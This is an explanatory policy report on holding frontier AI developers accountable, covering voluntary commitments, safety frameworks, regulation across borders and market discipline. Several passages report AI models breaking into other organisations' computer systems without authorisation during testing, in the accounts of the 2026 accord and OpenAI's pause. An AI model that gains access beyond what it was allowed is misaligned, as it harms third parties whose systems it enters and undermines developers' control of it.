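# Self-Governance and Regulation as Ways of Holding Frontier AI Developers Accountable Across Borders

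## What does it mean to hold an AI developer accountable?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. There are a dozen or so, nearly all American or Chinese, and they sell their models worldwide. Holding one of them accountable means making it explain its conduct to someone who can judge that conduct and impose consequences. People disagree about who should have that role. Under self-governance, a company or its industry writes the rules, applies them and can change them. Under statute, a legislature writes the rules and regulators or courts enforce them. The choice affects more than the companies and their customers. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help someone attack a hospital, harming patients who may never have heard of the developer. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality.

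The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, grades nine developers in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are American, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. Microsoft also trains its own models but is not among the nine. American companies still produce more of the top models, but *Inside the AI Index*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), put Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

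### The parts of accountability

Much of the writing on AI uses the definition of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, who had the institutions of the European Union in mind, defines it as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, or even a single journalist. Applying this definition to an AI developer means asking who answers, to whom, for what conduct, based on what information, and with what consequence. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications that run on language models, also includes the standard against which the forum judges, and treats the relation as absent if any element is missing.

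Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think explaining and debating one's conduct is enough. Bovens argues that a sanction must also be possible, even if nobody ever uses it, because this separates being held to account from merely providing information. Transparency alone is therefore not enough, since a developer can publish two hundred pages on its model's dangers, addressed to nobody in particular, without risking any sanction. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, take the same view of the records a company keeps of its own decisions. They argue that a record makes the company answerable, but that accountability requires that the explanation be able to lead to correction, repair or punishment.

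Bovens defines consequences broadly, though, to include both fines and a ruined reputation. An actor can also take on the duty to answer voluntarily, for example by agreeing to an audit nobody required, so self-governance can qualify as accountability. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's scheme to AI companies' voluntary commitments, meaning public promises with no legal penalty attached, and rated their accountability "failing" on the grounds that companies disclose what they choose, no forum can make them justify a safety decision, and nobody can impose a consequence. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings. The last point seems too strong under Bovens's definition, since a customer who leaves does impose a consequence of a kind, though whether enough customers ever leave is an empirical question. The point about disclosure is also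 slightly out of date, because in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. Even so, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an outsider at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

### A skipped safety test

In an invented case, a developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework promises to test whether each new model can break into computer networks. After a rival announces a release date, the developer ships its own model a week before that date, without the test, and writes in the accompanying report that it "followed its framework". Nobody has been harmed yet, and about fifteen employees know the test was skipped.

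| Forum | What it could learn | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| A business customer | Whatever the developer publishes, plus anything the contract entitles the customer to see | Ask questions, delay the purchase, switch supplier, or claim breach if the contract mentions the test |
| A journalist | What employees leak, and what outside experts notice is missing from the report | Publish, and leave the consequences to others |
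| A shareholder | Company filings and answers at meetings; a large investor may hear more in private | Vote against directors, sell, or sue over misleading statements |
| A regulator | As much as statute entitles it to demand, which may be everything or nothing | Order the test, fine the company or suspend sales, if it has those powers |
| A court | Documents and sworn testimony, once someone brings a case | Award damages, forbid further sales, impose penalties |

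These forums rely on one another. The journalist cannot punish anyone. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and audit offices often can't either, and instead expose failures for a parliament or minister to act on. A leaked email could prompt the customer's question and the regulator's file, or it could come to nothing. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which examines how people without formal power demand an account of AI systems, notes that those who face such demands may comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect responsibility or refuse outright.

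A court can extract more from a developer than any other forum can, but it has to wait for someone with a legal claim, and almost nobody has one if the untested model has caused no harm. If the promise to test was purely voluntary, skipping the test would break no law, so a claimant would probably have to argue that the company misled buyers or investors. It would have been easier for the developer to delete the promise from its framework the week before it skipped the test. It would then have broken no rule, and every forum in the table would have had less basis for holding it accountable.

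Someone would also have to decide whom to blame. An engineer dropped the test from the schedule, a manager approved the change, an executive had set the date, and the board never asked about it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation responsible as a whole, as courts and regulators often do, without working out who did what. It can also blame the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to their part. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for every consequential decision, so that responsibility is not lost in committees.

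### From self-governance to statute

How much a forum can do about the missing test depends on who wrote the rule and who can punish a breach. In pure self-governance the developer has both roles, as in the invented case. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, also considers industry self-regulation, in which participating companies set the standards and rely on reputation, contracts and peer pressure to enforce them. One example it gives is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Companies that don't join such a body have no obligations to it. The study rates industry self-regulation the weakest of its four scenarios. Three of the mechanisms it considers cannot work in that scenario because they need a trusted third party to vouch for what a company attests.

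Industry bodies can do more when the law backs them. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how governments get companies to comply, gives the example of the National Association of Securities Dealers, which inspected its own members under US securities law. The association inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while the government inspected 5.5% of non-member dealers in 1969.

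The book's own proposal, enforced self-regulation, goes further. Each company writes detailed rules to fit its operations. A public agency approves them or sends them back, and interest groups may comment. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. An internal compliance team does most of the inspecting, while government inspectors check that the team is independent and tough. If managers overrule the team, its director must tell the agency or face criminal liability.

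The reasoning is that insiders are better at finding problems. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, head office sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week at a time, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year. The penalties are there because a company may still prefer to ignore the faults it finds. Under this arrangement, the hypothetical developer would have needed the agency's consent to drop the test, and shipping without it would have been an offence even if nobody was harmed.

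Under ordinary statute, the legislature or a regulator writes the rule and applies it to every developer. A company cannot change it the week before a release. But the rule may fit some companies badly, and it may go out of date, which Ayres and Braithwaite thought a particular danger where technology changes quickly.

Self-governance and regulation look surprisingly similar on paper. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's study of developments up to June 2026, compared six US state bills, the EU's code of practice, a set of company pledges from a summit in Seoul and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine contained the same four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. They differ in scope and in whether anyone can punish a breach.

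### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator with the power to fine should begin with persuasion, and they use an enforcement pyramid to explain why this works. Most regulatory work happens at the broad base, where the regulator tries to persuade the company. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and at the tip revokes it. Each step is harsher than the one below and used less often. A company that knows the higher steps exist has good reason to settle matters at the base.

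Part of the argument comes from game theory. A regulator and a company both do better by cooperating than by fighting, but the company will be tempted to cheat if it expects no retaliation. When the two deal with each other repeatedly, tit-for-tat often does well. This strategy means cooperating first, retaliating when the other side cheats, and forgiving when it stops. The rest of the argument comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, where he found executives with mixed motives. Some complied only when it benefited them. Many complied because it was the law, or because they cared about patients or miners, and they resented being treated as crooks. Persuasion alone lets the first group break the rules unpunished, and heavy punishment makes the second less willing to cooperate. Heavy punishment is also expensive, since a punitive mining inspectorate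 will, according to the book, spend more time in court than in mines.

Intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe one. A broadcasting regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, and the station's owners know that. An AI regulator that could only shut down a model would have the same problem if hospitals and ministries relied on that model.

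In the invented case, the regulator might start by phoning the developer and telling it to run the test that week, publish the result and explain the omission. That would probably be enough if the regulator could follow up with a fine or a suspension. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has to make such calls without those powers. Rost notes that, as of early 2026, it could not compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release, and developers could withdraw its access at any time.

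There is fairly little direct evidence for the pyramid. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, one group held enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting oil rigs, and almost never used them, which fits the theory. But Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others. Regulators who have tried gradual escalation have also often found it difficult.

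The book applies the same reasoning to whole industries. A government can let companies regulate themselves while credibly threatening to impose enforced self-regulation if that fails, and then direct command with penalties. On this view, self-governance and statute can work together, because the prospect of statute gives companies a reason to make self-governance work.

### Home and host countries

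All of this assumes a regulator with authority over the company, but most of a frontier developer's users live under governments that have little authority over it. The home country is where a developer has its legal seat and management, and that country's law binds the company most directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a government's domestic task as covering two groups of models: those that anyone trains on its territory, and those that companies headquartered there train anywhere. A host country is any other country where the company sells, operates or has users.

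A car maker enters host countries one at a time, and officials can hold its cars at the border. A frontier model usually runs in data centres in a few countries, but a user in Nairobi can reach it through a browser. The developer may have no office, staff or bank account in Kenya. Unless it blocks particular countries, most of the world can become host countries on the day of release. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Those copies keep working in a host country even if the developer later withdraws the original.

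A developer may therefore have to answer to several forums that apply different criteria and want different information, a situation Bovens calls "many eyes". If the invented developer had users in ninety countries, ninety governments might care about a test that one office skipped, and most of them could not demand any documents. Many also lack the means to act on what they learned. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose writing group came from Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

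Host governments can pass extraterritorial law, which applies to companies or conduct abroad, and enforce it by fining a local subsidiary or blocking the service. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which examines the UK's options, argues that overly strict rules might deny British users the technology without much reducing the risk worldwide, while doing nothing would leave the country with few tools to respond if harm occurred.

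The home government can cut off the hosts' access. According to CSIS, the US government blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models in June 2026 using an export control, a rule against supplying technology to foreigners without permission. Bovens would class this as control rather than accountability, because it directs a company's conduct without requiring the company to explain or justify anything.

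### The main positions

According to CSIS, the US administration wants a light national law that would override state laws. Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, proposes an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight that would set standards and verify voluntary audits. He considers this approach nimble enough to keep people safe without slowing progress. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, would have the industry write binding rules under government oversight, because competition weakens promises that companies make alone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes using lawsuits for damages to make developers bear the costs they impose on others, but accepts that they must bear some of them.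 Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argue that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI, and Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, objects to letting those who wield the power write its rules. The newsletter fathomai, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argues that oversight needs the technical knowledge of private companies, but that which risks a society accepts is a question of values, and only government can give the public a say in it.

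## Have AI developers kept their voluntary promises?

The US government has relied on voluntary promises from AI developers since July 2023. The Biden administration called the first set "only a first step" towards binding obligations and expected new laws to follow (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*). President Trump, by contrast, opposes federal legislation and wants the companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed an accord with Trump, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

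### The case for voluntary promises

Supporters of voluntary promises usually cite speed first. *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that companies and officials can write and refine promises much faster than a legislature can pass a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson inadvertently gave an example in September 2026. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's AI principles, which were less than two years old.

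Supporters also think the companies understand their models better than any official could. Trump told reporters that it would be very hard for an outsider to get into the models because "they're very complex". Industry groups made a similar argument when a US government agency asked for comments on AI accountability. They predicted that government-written technical standards would quickly go out of date, according to *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*, an analysis of the comments by the IAPP, a privacy association.

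In a law review article, Mueller (2026) defends private technical standards as a "second-best" approach for a world where ideal governance is unattainable. Mueller argues that they do better than traditional regulation on expertise, participation and adaptability, and that they work better across borders because engineers in many countries can adopt one standard without waiting for their governments to agree. Mueller also concedes that such standards are not binding.

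A voluntary practice can also be a trial run for a law. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives the example of early airlines, which adopted safety practices through their industry associations that later became the basis for federal aviation rules. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the 2023 White House commitments among the things a federal system could build on. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety strongly supported those commitments, partly because it hoped binding rules would follow.

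The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is sympathetic to self-governance but wants the public to be able to see it working. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, its policy analyst Londoño (2026) calls the September accord a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. In August he had been much more critical of a voluntary, invitation-only scheme for testing new models. The White House reportedly planned to publish neither the framework nor the results. In *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), he asked how people would know that the models had no serious faults, and whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable once the government had given its approval.

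This is a reasonable case, but most of it concerns who should write the rules and how fast. The trial-run argument also depends on companies following the rules visibly enough for legislators to learn from the result. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023), Ee and O'Brien thought the promises could become either a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

### What the companies promised

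Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

- red-team their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses, using both staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
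- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy a model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

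Some of the promises were specific, such as limiting access to model weights to people whose jobs required it. Others, such as a general commitment to "advancing privacy, protecting children", were so loose that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them. Where a promise mentioned particular models, the July text covered only those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so the promise did not apply to a model that only matched its rivals. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

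Ee and O'Brien noticed a larger gap. The companies promised to test their models but did not explain how a bad result would affect the decision to release them. A developer could find that its model helped people plan cyberattacks, publish a summary of the finding, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promise. In *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, the law firm Slaughter and May noted another problem, that the companies would already be testing their models before release.

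The Seoul commitments of May 2024 addressed the gap about release, at least on paper. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists sixteen signatories, including most of the large American developers, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu, now Z.ai. Each promised to publish how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, and most of today's safety frameworks come from that promise. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the companies had also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. That is a much more demanding promise than any in the 2023 commitments, but each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk and can change it.

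The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, followed a bad summer. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. They agreed to set up four layers of control for frontier models:

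1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
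4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the four layers law later.

Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". He also promised to name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The administration has followed up to some extent. Officials from its AI task force met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

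Those involved disagreed about how much the accord settled. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Trump compared it to a constitution and that his adviser David Sacks credited him with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thought that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

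The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by providing for people to check compliance, but those people report to the company's own board. It gives customers, journalists and foreign governments no right to see anything, and none of its four layers commits a company to holding back a model.

### Scoring the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the 2023 commitments. The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, and gave each of the sixteen companies a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. Two of them scored all the indicators separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They used only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December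 2024.

The companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other ten averaged 40.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

The scores vary at least as much by promise. Marking AI-generated sound and images scored highest, averaging 92.2%. Many companies earned those points because they made no models that produce sound or images, but the eight that did still averaged 83.9%. Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws averaged 34.4%, and half the companies scored zero on it.

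Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, and summaries may repeat either figure, but only 17% fits the company scores. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators, which leaves Amazon and Google with at most one each. The total is therefore at most eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

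Individual indicators show the contrast better than the averages do:

| What the company promised | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Join a forum that actually shares information on risks | 7 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
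| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All sixteen developers got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the consortium's members shared any information about risks, so they gave no further credit for belonging to it.

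The 53% figure reflects what companies have made public, so it doesn't show that they kept half their promises. A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, and apart from the promise to publish reports, the companies had never promised to provide any. A company might protect its model weights very well and have good reasons not to describe how. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. Scores can also be too high, because a 1 rests on the company's own account. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

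The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, though both had more than fifteen months to produce evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The study covered only companies that signed, so it cannot compare them with similar companies that did not.

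Wang and colleagues point out that a public promise can do harm by giving the impression that a company is acting when it has changed nothing. They recommend that future promises state what evidence would show that they have been kept, and suggest that companies publish a progress report after six months.

### Grading the safety frameworks

The safety frameworks that came out of the Seoul commitments gave outsiders something more concrete to grade. In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practices from all the others would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. The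 scores measure what companies have promised, so they don't show whether a company follows its framework or how carefully it behaves.

In a 2026 comparison with ordinary regulation, Rost rates voluntary commitments "failing" for accountability and the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices "strong". The FDA rates higher because it reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can order recalls or withdraw its authorisation. Rost cannot tell from six cases whether frontier models are inherently harder to oversee than medical devices or the voluntary arrangements are weak because the laboratories designed them that way.

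### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before most of its rivals had one. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be, with higher levels requiring stronger safeguards. In it, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their capabilities grew faster than it could build the safeguards. Except in extreme emergencies, this commitment did not depend on what anyone else did.

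The policy did affect the company's conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards of the next level. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security requirement, which no longer called for protection against some employees who might try to steal the model's weights. This resembles what the invented developer does when it deletes a promise shortly before having to keep it, although Anthropic published the change.

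In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

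Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company also argued that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements without government help, and that governments had done less than it had hoped in 2023.

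Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read a draft and took the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up without ever setting off an alarm. Other critics objected that the promise had mattered because it was unilateral. They argued that a commitment to pause matters most when rivals are racing ahead, and that Anthropic had known in 2023 that it would have rivals.

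Both sides have a point. When several developers are similarly advanced, a pause by one of them might well achieve little. But if so, no developer's promise to pause alone was ever likely to survive competition, and Anthropic's reasoning supports rules that bind all developers at once. Laws requiring companies to follow their published frameworks would not by themselves have prevented this revision, because a company can weaken its framework and still comply.

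### Exceptions for what rivals do

Even before the 2026 revision, Anthropic's safeguards depended partly on what competitors did. Its 2024 policy allowed it to lower them if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

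OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a similar clause, which says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

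Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser. It recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole, and whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do. Meta's framework from the same year doesn't need an exception, because its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Meta's model no longer meets that condition once a rival's model can do the same thing.

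OpenAI is the easiest company to hold to its version, because it has to tell the public. But in all of these, the developer decides whether the condition has been met. The clauses can also trigger one another. A careless release by one company gives a second grounds to relax its standards, and the second company's next model gives grounds to a third. The total risk keeps rising, even though each company can truthfully say it added only a little to it.

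### Do companies keep only the cheap promises?

The compliance scores partly fit this suspicion. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Very few showed that they had tested for every listed risk or given their safety teams real authority, either of which could delay a product.

Cost doesn't explain all of the results. A programme that pays outsiders to report flaws is cheap for a company of this size, and publicity makes it work better, yet half the companies got no credit for one. None got credit for helping citizens to understand AI, which must be among the cheapest promises to keep. Vague wording probably explains part of this. Companies did well at marking AI-generated images, even though it takes substantial engineering. Many of them followed an existing industry standard, and six of the eight companies concerned sat on the steering committee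 of the coalition behind it. This gives some support to Mueller's view that shared standards can change what companies do.

The 2026 accord is too recent to test in this way. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking or had promised some of its steps, so the external audits will probably be a better test than the internal controls, particularly if an auditor finds something that would delay a release.

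OpenAI has provided the best recent evidence on whether developers keep expensive promises, and it is mixed. On 28 September 2026 the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model", and he postponed the company's stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions. These are real costs. But OpenAI, which had the highest score of the sixteen companies in the study by Wang and colleagues, became more cautious only after its models had hacked into outside systems, and by then it was facing a class-action lawsuit over one of the breaches. The New York Times reported that same week that executives had brushed aside internal security warnings months before the hacking began and had pushed for faster testing.

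## Do customers and public opinion punish unsafe AI developers?

The lawsuit and bad press that OpenAI faced in September 2026 may have mattered more than anything the company had promised. Market discipline is the idea that customers leave a company that behaves badly, and that fear of losing them keeps it careful without a regulator's help. Public opinion also includes people who buy nothing from a developer but can refuse to work for it, oppose its buildings or vote for politicians who would restrict it.

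### When customers can keep a company careful

Market discipline depends on buyers who are informed, have real alternatives, and suffer the harm themselves. A restaurant that poisons its diners soon loses them because they know they fell ill and can guess where, they can eat somewhere else, and they were the ones harmed.

Customers can judge an AI model's speed, price and usefulness in an afternoon, but they have to rely on what the developer publishes to judge whether it would help someone break into a hospital's network. In the hypothetical case of the skipped test, a customer comparing the developer with a more careful rival would see two similar safety reports. The rival has spent money on safety work that customers can't see, so it will struggle to charge them for it.

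Consumers have alternatives. At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistants, Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude had 10.3%, according to figures from the data company Sensor Tower in InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026). Someone who only wants help with emails can switch in minutes, but a company that has built its software around one model has much more work to do. Switching improves safety only if the rival is safer, and if all the leading developers skip the same test, customers have no better option among them.

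Even a well-informed buyer with plenty of alternatives may have no reason to switch developers if the harm falls on somebody else. A marketing agency loses nothing when a criminal uses the agency's preferred model to attack a hospital. The hospital may not be a customer, and if it is, cancelling its subscription won't protect it, because the attacker can still use the model.

### Why a rational firm might release too early

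Suppose a developer could delay a release to fix a safety problem. The delay would cost it $500 million in lost sales but remove a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $5 billion and outsiders another $50 billion.

The developer's expected saving from the delay is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. That is much less than the $500 million the delay would cost, so it releases the model. Society as a whole, including the developer, has an expected saving of 2% of $55 billion, or $1.1 billion, and would be better off if the developer waited. The developer can make this decision honestly and while agreeing with its critics about every number.

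The developer would wait only if the chance of an accident were above 10%, since 10% of its $5 billion loss is $500 million. Society would want it to wait at anything above about 0.9%. At the original 2%, waiting would pay for the developer only if its own loss from an accident were above $25 billion, five times the assumed $5 billion.

The example simplifies the cost of delay by making it the same for the developer and society. Some of the developer's lost sales would go to rivals, so society would lose less than $500 million from the lost sales. But users would also have to wait for a better model. If that model were extremely useful, the total cost of delay could exceed $1.1 billion, and society would then prefer the release too.

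Believers in market discipline can reply that the $5 billion figure is too low because it omits the business lost when customers leave in disgust. Whether lost reputation could raise the figure to something like $25 billion depends on how markets treat companies that cause harm, which economists have studied in other industries.

### Markets punish fraud more than pollution

Most of the evidence comes from event studies. Researchers measure how far a company's share price moves after bad news, beyond what the market's general movement would predict. They then subtract fines, damages and other direct costs from the resulting loss in the company's market value. The remainder is their estimate of lost reputation, which is the money investors expect the company to lose as customers, suppliers and lenders leave or demand better terms.

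Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, separated reputational losses from legal penalties in all 585 cases in which US authorities took action between 1978 and 2002 against a company for misrepresenting its finances. The companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss was the share price falling to where honest accounts would have put it, 8.8% was expected legal penalties, and the remaining two-thirds was lost reputation. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus $3.08, of which $2.71 was reputational. Fines and other legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large.

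Environmental violations turned out very differently. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluting companies also lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties would explain. The asset manager Mirova published a summary of the paper, and Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* gives the main figures:

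| | Misrepresenting finances | Breaking environmental law |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 585, from 1978 to 2002 | 478, from 1980 to 2000 |
| Average fall in market value | 38% as the news came out | 1.69% at the first report of an allegation, 1.58% at formal charges |
| Average legal cost | $23.5 million in penalties | $13.2 million in fines or damages; $93.6 million for compliance or clean-up |
| Reputational loss | Over 7.5 times the legal penalties | Too small to distinguish from zero |

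Among the environmental cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, but the average loss in share value was only 0.62%, leaving no loss to attribute to reputation. In a narrower comparison that excluded cases the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but that could easily have been chance. Companies lost more when they faced bigger fines, whatever kind of damage they had done.

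The data are old, and social media might have made customers less forgiving. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019, *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*) checked by repeating the study with the original data and then with more recent cases. They confirmed the first result. In the newer cases, share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant on average.

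The usual explanation is that fraud harms people who do business with the company. A lender who has seen false accounts will charge more next time, and a customer will wonder what else the company has lied about. Pollution can harm people who live downstream from a factory, but they usually have no contract with it to cancel.

An AI accident could resemble either fraud or pollution. A developer that leaked its customers' confidential documents, or lied to them about its testing, would probably suffer large reputational losses. One whose model helped somebody attack a third party would be closer to the polluter. In the example, if reputational losses were 7.5 times the legal penalties, as with fraud, about $3 billion in penalties would bring the developer's total loss to $25 billion and make it wait. If reputational losses were near zero, as with pollution, the law would have to impose almost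 the whole $25 billion. This is only an illustration, since a ratio from accounting scandals may not hold for AI accidents on this scale, but it suggests that the legal penalty needed depends heavily on who is harmed.

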